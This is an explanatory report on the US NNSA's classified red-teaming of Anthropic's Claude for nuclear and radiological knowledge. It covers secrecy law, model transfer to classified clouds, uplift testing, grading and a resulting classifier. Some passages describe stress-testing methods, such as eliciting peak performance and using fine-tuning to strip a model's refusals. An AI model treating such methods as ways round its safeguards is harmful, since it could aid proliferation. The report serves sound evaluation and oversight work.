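# Classified government testing of commercial AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

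## What nuclear secrecy law covers and who does the testing

Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has tested commercial AI models to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. The models it tests are versions of Claude, which the AI company Anthropic sells to the public. NNSA runs the tests in a classified environment, meaning a computer system approved to hold secret information and cut off from public networks. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). About a year into the testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that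 labels conversations on nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. By August 2025 Anthropic was running it on part of Claude's traffic.

A company that wants to stop its model from helping someone build a nuclear bomb has to know which answers would help, and it may not know. The people who do mostly work for the government and its laboratories, and the law forbids them to tell anyone without the right clearance. The topic of a conversation reveals little about whether it is dangerous. Anthropic points out that the same physics underlies power reactors and weapons, and a developer often cannot tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic also owes its users privacy, so it could not simply give their conversations to a weapons agency to assess.

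### Restricted Data

Most American secrets rest on an executive order. Presidents have set the rules that way since 1940, as the Congressional Research Service, in *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), recounts, and under those rules information becomes secret only when an authorized official decides that it should. Nuclear information has a statute of its own. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* Congress created a category called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 carried it over with changes. The current definition takes in "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

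- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is the statute's name for plutonium and certain kinds of uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on the US secrecy system, that anything within the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, without anyone having to classify it, and that the government's power under the Act is to remove information from the category. Such information is therefore called "born classified" or "born secret". The rule applies no matter who produced the information, so a private physicist with no government contract could in principle work something out and then have no right to possess it. The definition also has no exception for data that a machine produces, so an AI model's output might conceivably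 qualify.

Congress chose this rule because it thought a new discovery in the field might be so important that it had to be controlled immediately. An early draft of the 1946 Act tried to leave basic science free and restrict only "related technical information". According to Quist, the two proved difficult to separate, and the final Act controlled nearly everything. The 1954 Act loosened the controls, mainly because American industry wanted to build power reactors. Under the 1946 Act, the government could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. The newer test, whether publication would bring "undue risk", leaves more room for judgment. The U.S. Code still commits the government both to controlling Restricted Data and to encouraging the spread of scientific information. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, began issuing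 permits that let private firms use Restricted Data for civil purposes.

In practice, the born-secret rule is less automatic than its name suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is only presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. The director considers, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists build a weapon and whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system less credible. If there is significant doubt, the director cannot classify it. For information that private people produce on their own, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the decision, and it must be in writing. Quist doubts that the Act allows officials this much discretion. The two do seem to conflict,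 because the statute makes the information secret automatically but the regulation leaves the decision to an official.

The government has seldom enforced this rule against private parties. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the same subject. It dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. Quist knows of no other lawsuit of this kind. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified privately produced information about a laser process for separating isotopes. *Nuclear Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2021) describes this as the most recent use of the power and calls the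 policy behind it "constitutionally questionable".

For an AI company, the more practical problem is finding out which information is secret. DOE's regulation lists six areas that officials presume to be secret and fourteen that they presume to be open. The open list includes basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment), the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced. Details of the critical steps in that production are on the secret list, so the same topic can be open or secret depending on the level of detail. DOE's classification guides define the boundary, but a company cannot simply look it up, because agencies must limit even the unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

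An AI company also cannot ask an expert with access to Restricted Data to mark its model's answers. People with that access must not confirm that something in the open literature is secret or technically accurate, because the confirmation can do more harm than the original publication. A leak does not automatically make information open. If Claude repeated a passage from a public website that was both correct and secret, the logic of the rule against confirmation would bar an NNSA scientist from saying so to an Anthropic engineer without clearance.

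### Levels, clearances and the information in between

The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification Brochure for DOE HQ* lists the same three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for nuclear secrets and for information classified under the executive order. The level depends on the damage a disclosure could do. Restricted Data is Top Secret if disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Confidential if it could cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

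A person needs a clearance to see Restricted Data. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of a contractor's employees before they saw it. Today, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a handbook for people who review government documents, a DOE "L" clearance gives access to Restricted Data at the Confidential level. A "Q" clearance, which takes a deeper background investigation, also gives access to the two higher levels. The armed forces use their own clearances. The holder must also need the particular information for the job, a rule that the wartime atomic bomb project enforced strictly. This limits what Anthropic could gain by having a few of its staff cleared, because an employee with a Q clearance could not share a secret fact with the colleagues who build the company's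 safeguards unless they were cleared for it too.

The government uses the term "controlled unclassified information" for information that is not classified but that holders may not publish or share freely. Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act create nuclear versions of it. Section 147, from 1980, covers the security measures that protect commercial nuclear sites and shipments. Congress added section 148 a year later at DOE's request. To define how much danger justifies control under section 147, lawmakers chose the phrase "could reasonably be expected to have" a significant adverse effect. They rejected "could have" as too loose, and "is likely to have", which would require better than even odds, as too strict.

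NNSA wrote a list for Anthropic of signs that separate worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones, which Anthropic calls risk indicators. Anthropic has said only that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to read it, and the level itself is not public. A reasonable guess is controlled unclassified information, since a whole team of engineers had to work from the list. An authorized reviewer presumably cleared the list before it left the agency, because DOE's rules require that for any document meant for release that might contain Restricted Data.

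### Nuclear weapons and radiological devices

A nuclear weapon gets its force from a nuclear explosion and requires special nuclear material, which is scarce and guarded by governments. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind is the "dirty bomb". It can contaminate a place and make people ill, but it is far less destructive than a nuclear weapon.

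Secrecy law treats nuclear and radiological knowledge differently. Hospitals and industry use radioactive material every day, and the 1946 Act provided for distributing it for "medical therapy" and "industrial uses". The definition of Restricted Data covers weapons and special nuclear material but does not mention these ordinary sources, so much of what a person would want to know for a radiological device probably falls outside it. Some of the subject must still be sensitive, because DOE's handbook for document reviewers has a separate heading for radiological weapons and dispersal devices. NNSA's remit for testing AI covers both kinds of risk. Anthropic's announcement of the classifier discussed nuclear weapons but did not mention radiological devices, so there is less public information about radiological testing.

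### The agency, the laboratories and the company

NNSA maintains the US nuclear stockpile and tries to keep weapons and weapons material from spreading. The second task is why it works on AI. DOE, through NNSA, leads the testing of the most advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. DOE also coordinates across the government on chemical, biological and other threats. A different part of DOE makes the government's rules on what counts as a nuclear secret, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Classification* page.

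Much of the expertise is at the DOE national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the scientific and engineering work on US nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code, these national security laboratories and the weapons factories make up the "nuclear security enterprise". Anthropic credits "DOE national laboratories" with helping to build the classifier but does not name them.

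Anthropic's product is a commercial language model, a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. It runs on computers that the company owns or rents, and customers normally reach it over the internet. Developers can connect it to a search engine, but what it picked up in training is spread through the whole system rather than stored as a list of facts. Even Anthropic therefore cannot print out an inventory of the information it contains about nuclear weapons, and someone has to question the model to find out.

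A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission or filters, so developers like Anthropic guard their weights closely. For the same reason, a model can run on a government network that has no connection to the outside.

In red-teaming, experts try to make a system do what it should not. An attentive layperson can recognize many kinds of failure, such as an abusive message, but nuclear failures are harder to judge because a wrong technical answer can look as convincing to an outsider as a right one. A well-aimed question may also reveal what the asker considers important. The testers therefore need to already know the classified information and work somewhere they are allowed to enter it into the model.

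A classifier is a separate and usually much simpler system that reads content and labels it. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter. The classifier can miss a dangerous conversation or flag a student's homework, and making it stricter tends to reduce the first error but increase the second. Anthropic reported that about 96 percent of the labels were right in a preliminary test. The classifier helps the company notice certain conversations and decide how to respond, but it does not change what Claude knows.

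### The procedure in outline

The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Anthropic, with the help of Amazon's cloud business, makes a Claude model available to NNSA in a classified environment.
2. NNSA's experts red-team the model there.
3. NNSA draws on what they found to write the risk indicators, in a form that Anthropic's staff may read.
4. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turn the indicators into a classifier.
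5. Anthropic generates synthetic prompts, which are test messages written for the purpose and not taken from real users (more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and runs them through the classifier.
6. NNSA checks whether the labels are right, and Anthropic revises the classifier and repeats the test.
7. Anthropic runs the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations and takes a second look at the ones it flags.
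8. Anthropic publishes an outline of the results and offers the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
9. The agency and the company decide whether to carry on with the next model, since the cooperation is voluntary.

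## Bringing a commercial model into a classified environment

An NNSA scientist cannot type a secret question into the public version of Claude, because that would disclose the question to people without clearances. Before testing can start, someone has to get the model and the secret questions into the same place, and there are roughly three ways to do that.

One option is to copy the model into a classified environment. Testers can then ask exactly what they want to know, follow up on partly correct answers, and draw on intelligence about what real groups have tried. If the model generates Restricted Data, it does so on a computer that may be approved to hold it. The drawbacks are that the company has to let its weights leave its control and someone has to repeat the engineering for every new model.

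Another approach is to write unclassified questions that resemble the classified ones and put them to the public model. This is cheap, can start on the day of release, and tests the product customers use. Google seems to have done something similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety tests, experts in radiological and nuclear subjects led open-ended assessments of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably without classified questions. But these questions measure general nuclear competence, and a model might have plenty of that without knowing the classified details. A list of such questions can also hint at classified information. If the public model produces a secret, it ends up on a commercial server, and the tester may not confirm it to the company.

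The agency could also get clearances for some of the company's staff and have them work inside the classified environment. They know how to get the best performance out of the model, and an engineer who has seen a failure can fix it faster than one who has only a vague description of it. But background investigations take time, and cleared employees could not tell their colleagues what they learned. They would still need a model to work on, so clearing staff is more of an addition to the copy than a substitute for it.

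For nuclear questions, the copy seems the best of the three options because testers need to ask about the classified details themselves. It would still make sense to try stand-in questions first on every new release and save the scarce classified testing time for following up on whatever those questions reveal.

### How Claude got in

NNSA and Anthropic chose to put a copy of Claude in a classified environment. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a Top Secret cloud for government customers, which DOE already used when its work with Anthropic began, according to Gault (2025) in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*. Anthropic also had a partnership with AWS, which it used to prepare Claude for government use. These existing arrangements probably saved a good deal of time, since nobody had to build a new facility or find a new supplier.

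Testing began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. By November NNSA was testing its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to last until February 2025. The partnership survived the change of president, though Axios had thought it unclear whether such partnerships would. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models for a year and that the evaluations were continuing, but it did not name the later models.

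Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024 and the first evaluation in the Top Secret environment to April 2024. Neither side seems to have explained the gap. Perhaps they signed an agreement in February and needed until April to get the model running. That would be quick for a Top Secret system, but plausible if DOE's part of the cloud was already in place.

It is also unclear which classified information the testers could use. Officials approve each classified system for particular kinds of information, so a Top Secret system may not be approved for Restricted Data. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a Secret/Restricted Data cloud, also built with AWS, and described it as the first cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" to process such data. "Enterprise" probably means that the approval covers all NNSA sites, so NNSA may have had a narrower approval, for a single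 project, when the 2024 testing took place. Or the testers may have left Restricted Data out of their questions and used other classified information. This matters for judging the programme, because testers who could not use Restricted Data would have had trouble asking about the most closely guarded details.

NNSA built the new cloud for its own weapons work. It connects the laboratories, plants and other sites so that weapons designers and producers can share tools, and it supports engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the order that set up the programme, President Trump told the Secretary of Energy to provide "secure cloud-based AI computing environments" that can train and run large models. Commercial models may therefore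 end up in NNSA's cloud as tools for its staff. But NNSA did not mention risk testing in its announcement, and there is no public evidence that the cloud hosts the Claude tests. The cloud is approved only up to Secret, so the most damaging Restricted Data, which is Top Secret, would have to stay elsewhere.

### Who told NNSA to do this

When the testing began, no published presidential order directed NNSA to test AI models in a classified system. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden issued that October, gave more general instructions as part of a government-wide programme on AI risk. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous testing), and to carry it out as far as the law and the budget allowed. The tools had to cover,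 at a minimum, outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop "model guardrails" against these threats, consult private AI companies, and do the work solely to guard against such threats.

On July 26, 2024, the White House reported in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that the tools and testbeds were complete. By then NNSA had been testing Claude for about three months.

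The White House called for classified testing in October 2024, in a National Security Memorandum known as NSM-25. It gave DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, three nuclear tasks, all with deadlines after President Trump took office.

| Task | Due | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Seek to develop rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. This included infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, the use of Restricted Data, automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal means of moving models in quickly and securely. | February 2025 | In force until June 2026. NNSA went on testing Claude, but there is no public account of how much of the infrastructure it built. |
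| Complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it at the right classification level. Test it without major changes and, where appropriate, with modifications that might improve its performance. | April 2025 | In force until June 2026. Anthropic reported continuing evaluations, but not how long they took. |
| Send the President at least one assessment a year, with findings, any corrective action needed (including action to protect Restricted Data), and a judgment on whether the test methods were adequate. | July 2025 | In force until June 2026. Whether DOE delivered any assessments is not public. |

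NNSA's lead role in nuclear and radiological testing also comes from this memorandum, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). NNSA had started testing Claude six months earlier, so the White House was partly giving formal backing to existing work.

President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's notice *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In a new order a few days later (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. DOE's tools and testbeds did not automatically disappear, and the Claude tests evidently passed the review or never came up in it. The duty to develop guardrails did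 lapse, and NNSA began work on the nuclear classifier, a clear example of such a guardrail, a few months later.

The memorandum lasted until June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The complaint did not mention testing models for nuclear risk. The published part of NSPM-11 does not require agencies to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. It directs DOE and other agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect American AI from theft and attack, which may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting personnel. A classified annex was due within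 90 days and could include a requirement for nuclear risk testing.

The administration does not seem to object to classified testing itself. In another order that month, the President told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). NNSA can presumably also keep testing models for nuclear knowledge under its general duty to stop the spread of weapons. But no publicly known presidential order currently requires it to test models by a certain date or report its findings, so officials can stop the testing without outsiders noticing.

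### What can go wrong with a copy

The model in the classified environment can fall behind the company's public releases, because someone has to move each new model into the classified cloud, adapt it to the hardware there and get it through a security review. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA's pilot with it was due to run into February 2025, the same month Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A reassuring result for the older model is weak evidence about the newer one, which may have more knowledge or better reasoning.

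The Biden White House anticipated this problem and asked in NSM-25 for ways to move models into classified environments quickly. But the 30 days for an evaluation started only when NNSA had the model at the right classification level, so a transfer could take six months without anyone missing the deadline, and the public could use the model throughout. A better rule would start the 30 days at public release or require the company to hand over the model before then.

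The gap still existed in June 2026, when the White House gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing procedures and close it. The White House was concerned that staff had worse models than the public, but closing the gap should help testers too. According to the White House, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had announced agreements a month earlier with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. Moving a commercial model into a classified system is becoming fairly routine. For Claude the bigger obstacle may be political, since the administration ordered agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products.

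A copy on a closed network can also behave differently from the product. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's filters and monitoring, often with web search and other tools, and the copy has none of these unless someone rebuilds them. Without the filters, the copy looks more dangerous than the product. Losing the tools has the opposite effect, because a model that can search the web might piece together an answer it could not give from training alone.

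The right setup depends on what NNSA wants to know. Someone who stole the weights would get no filters, so the bare copy is the right one for testing that case. To find out what a customer could get, the testers need the filters and some substitute for the web, such as a stored collection of open literature. NSM-25 added the case of models modified to perform better, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a model a little more on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, so it gives testers a better idea of the knowledge the model contains, but it requires deeper access than a chat window. NNSA and Anthropic have not published which of these setups they used.

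Each additional copy of the model's weights also creates another place from which they could be stolen. A Top Secret cloud is probably among the harder places to steal from, and the main dangers are insiders and the transfer itself. Anthropic can reduce the insider risk by having testers send their questions through an interface, so that they never handle the files. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data out of reach even of the people who run the machine, would go further. The White House listed secure enclaves among the privacy technologies in the 2023 order. That order also directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report who held their weights and how they protected them, but this requirement ended when the order did.

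### Whether the company can learn from the questions

While the company worries about its weights, the government worries about what the company might learn. Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and has a background in nuclear safety. In Gault's article, she questions whether largely unregulated private companies should have access to such sensitive government data. She also argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so Claude is no threat if it never had access to nuclear secrets. If she is right about that, the most important precaution is to keep Anthropic from training on nuclear secrets.

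Answering a question does not change a model's weights. While Claude writes a reply, the computer holds the conversation in temporary memory, and the weights stay as they were. The question has a lasting effect only if someone saves the conversation and then trains a model on it, or if the record gets out some other way. Four technical arrangements would prevent this:

- The copy only answers questions. Its operators make the weights read-only and do no training in that environment.
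- NNSA keeps the records of the conversations inside the classified system, and nobody at Anthropic sees them without a clearance and a need to know.
- The model goes in, but no weights, records or usage statistics come out. Only findings that a classification reviewer has approved may leave.
- NNSA deletes the copy when the work is over. If anyone has fine-tuned it on classified material, the new weights may contain secrets, so NNSA has to treat them as classified and cannot give them back.

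A contract would put the same terms in writing. It would forbid training on the government's questions, make the records government property, let the government inspect the arrangement and require the company to report any leak. NNSA and Anthropic have not published their contract, so outsiders cannot tell which of these protections exist. If the network really is cut off, that isolation provides most of the protection regardless of the contract, because Anthropic cannot train on conversations that never reach it.

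NNSA deliberately gave Anthropic some information, including the risk indicators and example prompts. Anthropic used the prompts to generate test cases for the classifier. If a reviewer missed a secret in these documents, the technical arrangements would not stop Anthropic's engineers from reading it.

Khlaaf's concern seems to apply more strongly to the weapons laboratories' everyday use of AI than to the testing. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore expanded its use of Claude for Enterprise, the version sold to large organizations, to about 10,000 scientists and other staff, and Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the research it would support. The staff presumably keep classified material out of it, but they send far more text than a red team would, normally to a service that Anthropic itself runs. Thousands of individually harmless questions from weapons scientists could still reveal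 what they are working on.

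## Testing what the model knows and reading the result

Once a copy of Claude is running in a classified environment, the testers have to decide what to ask it and how to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Anthropic describes the aim of the testing as assessing its models for "nuclear proliferation risks". Wendin Smith, then in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, told Axios in 2024 that it was a national security imperative to test whether AI could generate outputs that might represent nuclear or radiological risks. NNSA has published almost nothing about how it tests, and the questions, grading method and findings are all unpublished. The best guide to its methods is how AI companies test for dangerous knowledge, although NNSA may do things differently.

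### Choosing an actor and a baseline

A tester first needs a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI and what they still lack, because the same answer can be useless to one person and valuable to another. An untrained individual who gets a correct explanation of weapon physics is hardly any closer to a bomb, because he has no nuclear material. A radiological device is a more realistic aim for him, so testers should probably worry more about that. An organized group may have trained people and money, and could benefit from help with planning or avoiding dead ends. A government with its own physicists and reactors already knows the basics, so the question is whether the model would save it years or help it hide the work.

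Companies tend to define the danger in terms of amateurs. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has a separate definition for nuclear threats, which covers a model that could "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without anyone detecting the effort. That seems to describe a government or an organized group better than an amateur. NNSA probably considers both, since Smith's job covered terrorists as well as the spread of weapons to more countries, but it has not confirmed this.

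The tester also needs a baseline. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available sources, so a correct answer that anyone can find in a library shows little uplift. The usual baseline is public sources alone. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools that existed in 2021. The fixed date makes sense because, if the baseline included the previous model, a new model that was only slightly better would look harmless.

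The cleanest way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups the same task, let only one of them use the model, and compare the results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has run such a trial on acquiring biological weapons. A nuclear version would be harder to organize because the participants' own work could be Restricted Data. Even the group using only library books would need clearances. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran an experiment very similar to the library-only half of such a trial.

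### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of others would follow. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory at Livermore began testing whether a small country could design a bomb without secret information. It assigned the work to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their physics doctorates, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

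*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the ground rules. The three physicists could read only unclassified literature, though they needed Q clearances and worked inside the laboratory's fence. They could ask the staff to run experiments and calculations, but the staff could use only openly published techniques and could not volunteer information. James Frank, a weapons designer at the laboratory, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way. The physicists and their supervising committee communicated only in writing, because a raised eyebrow could have shown the physicists that they were on the right track.

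The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which went into the final report and other documentation. They could not judge whether the design would have worked and had to wait for the laboratory's assessment. Dobson later recalled Frank saying that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Two of the laboratory's reviewers had reservations. According to the Nuclear Museum, they ran calculations with computer codes that the physicists did not have and got some different results.

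The experiment covered only the design. The laboratory deliberately left out engineering, manufacturing and the production of nuclear material, which the National Security Archive still considers the most significant barrier. Frank also put the physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design. John Aristotle Phillips is a partial counterexample. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that he designed a weapon on paper from public information in 1976, as a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, and that the government classified his work. But the government can classify a design that would not have worked, so his case is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment.

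The experiment gives testers of AI models a high baseline for good physicists, who could produce a credible design from public sources by 1966. Far more literature is public now, so a model that explains the general principles gives such physicists very little. Uplift would mean that they finish in much less time, or that weaker physicists also succeed. Dobson and Selden also found that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. A model could help a great deal with that, but a tester who only asks it a fixed list of questions would never notice.

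The choice of sources is sensitive too. When DOE released the laboratory's reports, its reviewers removed the bibliography and all discussion of the open publications that the physicists had used. DOE evidently thinks that a list of the useful publications would help someone, even though each one is unclassified. A model that picks the useful documents out of a large library may therefore provide uplift without stating any classified information.

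### Asking the questions and grading the answers

OpenAI's test of its o1 model, which used no classified information, is one of the most detailed public examples. The *o1 System Card* (2024), the report on abilities, risks and safeguards that OpenAI published with the model, describes the test. OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects with experience in industry and government, and trained them on its risk levels. The specialists held 42 free-form conversations with o1 to see whether it could assist with weapons development, and rated 32 of them Low risk and 10 Medium.

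The company also gave the model two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One set had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to proliferation. The other had 87 harder questions that required expert knowledge, calculations and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). The released version of o1 got 70 percent of the harder set right. OpenAI reported human scores for some of its biology tests, but it did not report how nuclear engineers or members of the public would have scored on these questions, so it is hard to tell whether 70 percent is alarming.

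Multiple-choice questions are quick to run, and a tester can reuse them to compare models. But they measure whether the model recognizes the correct answer, since it is listed among the options. Conversations with an expert are closer to real misuse because the expert can follow up, point out errors and ask for the next step. They take much longer, and the result depends on the expert's skill at asking questions.

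In either format, the tester has to elicit the model's best performance, for example by asking several times or giving it tools. For the conversations, OpenAI used a version of o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The released version refused all the prompts that had led to Medium or initially High ratings, and OpenAI gave it a Low rating for nuclear and radiological weapons, which depends on the model continuing to refuse. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because people may later find ways to get more out of the model.

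Amazon's contractor for biology, Nemesys Insights, had three experts score each response from 0 to 10 separately for accuracy, completeness and safety. The experts didn't see one another's scores and presumably didn't know which model had written the response. According to Krishna and colleagues, the direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Separate scores would also be useful for nuclear questions, because an answer can be accurate but leave out an essential step.

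An uncleared nuclear expert may not know what that step is. If the model describes a procedure and gets one detail wrong, the mistake might be trivial or might waste a year of a group's time, and the information needed to tell which may be classified. An uncleared grader can therefore flag a convincing answer that would never work, or miss a short remark that happens to be classified. OpenAI's experts initially rated 4 of the 42 conversations High, and other experts later lowered all 4 to Low or Medium. The first raters may have been too cautious, but nobody at OpenAI could be sure without the classified facts.

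Access to classified information also improves the questions. NNSA's experts know which problems delayed real weapons programmes, so they can concentrate on those and skip topics that sound dangerous but are already in textbooks. This is probably a bigger advantage than better grading, because grading only covers the questions that testers thought to ask.

### Which other developers measured nuclear knowledge

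OpenAI was testing for nuclear knowledge before NNSA began its work with Claude. Outside experts tested GPT-4, released in March 2023, on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. They questioned both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that the model made research faster, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 would not be enough for proliferation but could change what information was available.

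In its report on o1, OpenAI acknowledged that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require collaboration with DOE. It repeated this in *Deep research*, the system card for an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI tested the agent on the same two sets of multiple-choice questions, this time without expert conversations. It believed that neither system could meaningfully assist in developing nuclear or radiological weapons, but added that this assessment was "limited by what we can test".

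In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from its main risk categories to a list of "Research Categories". The list is for capabilities that need more study to measure rigorously or that fail some other test for close tracking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but gives none for nuclear risk.

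OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and that anyone attempting it also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. The framework covers all CBRN risks, but its two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it cannot take this precaution for nuclear weapons if there is no nuclear threshold.

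Google has asked its models nuclear questions, but there does not seem to be a published nuclear score. Besides the expert-led sessions on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company reported three public benchmarks for the model, none of which was a nuclear question set, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute's next comparison, from November 2025, again listed nuclear and radiological capabilities among those Google had evaluated. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* both include nuclear threats in their definition of CBRN risk.

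Krishna and colleagues present their results for Amazon's Nova Premier as an evaluation of CBRN risk and conclude that the model is safe to release, but the evaluation barely covered nuclear weapons. The automated part had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and two tests of whether the model could correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. The closest the evaluation came to nuclear weapons was including radiochemical separations among the multiple-choice topics. The human part had 120 prompts, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems. Nemesys accordingly limited its conclusion to biological threats. Amazon's decision to release the model may have been right, but these tests provide almost no evidence about its nuclear knowledge.

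xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more open about the gap. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes the sentence "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities" and points to the strength of existing controls against proliferation. Those controls are a fairly good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, since they restrict the necessary material. They are a weaker reason for radiological devices, because hospitals and factories around the world use radioactive sources.

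Anthropic's own published tests seem to have a similar gap. Nearly all the Anthropic tests that the Future of Life Institute listed in July 2025 are about biology, and none is specifically about nuclear weapons. Anthropic appears to rely on NNSA for nuclear testing. This is reasonable, given what NNSA's experts know, but it leaves outsiders with no unclassified nuclear score for Claude to compare with OpenAI's.

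### What a poor result shows

If NNSA's testers found that Claude could not answer their questions, that would prove very little, according to Khlaaf, the critic from the AI Now Institute. In Gault's WIRED article, she suggests that Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. If so, it would do badly however good the questions were, and the result would not be evidence that the testers had probed thoroughly. She also called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the nuclear classifier, is meant to prepare for the risks of future models.

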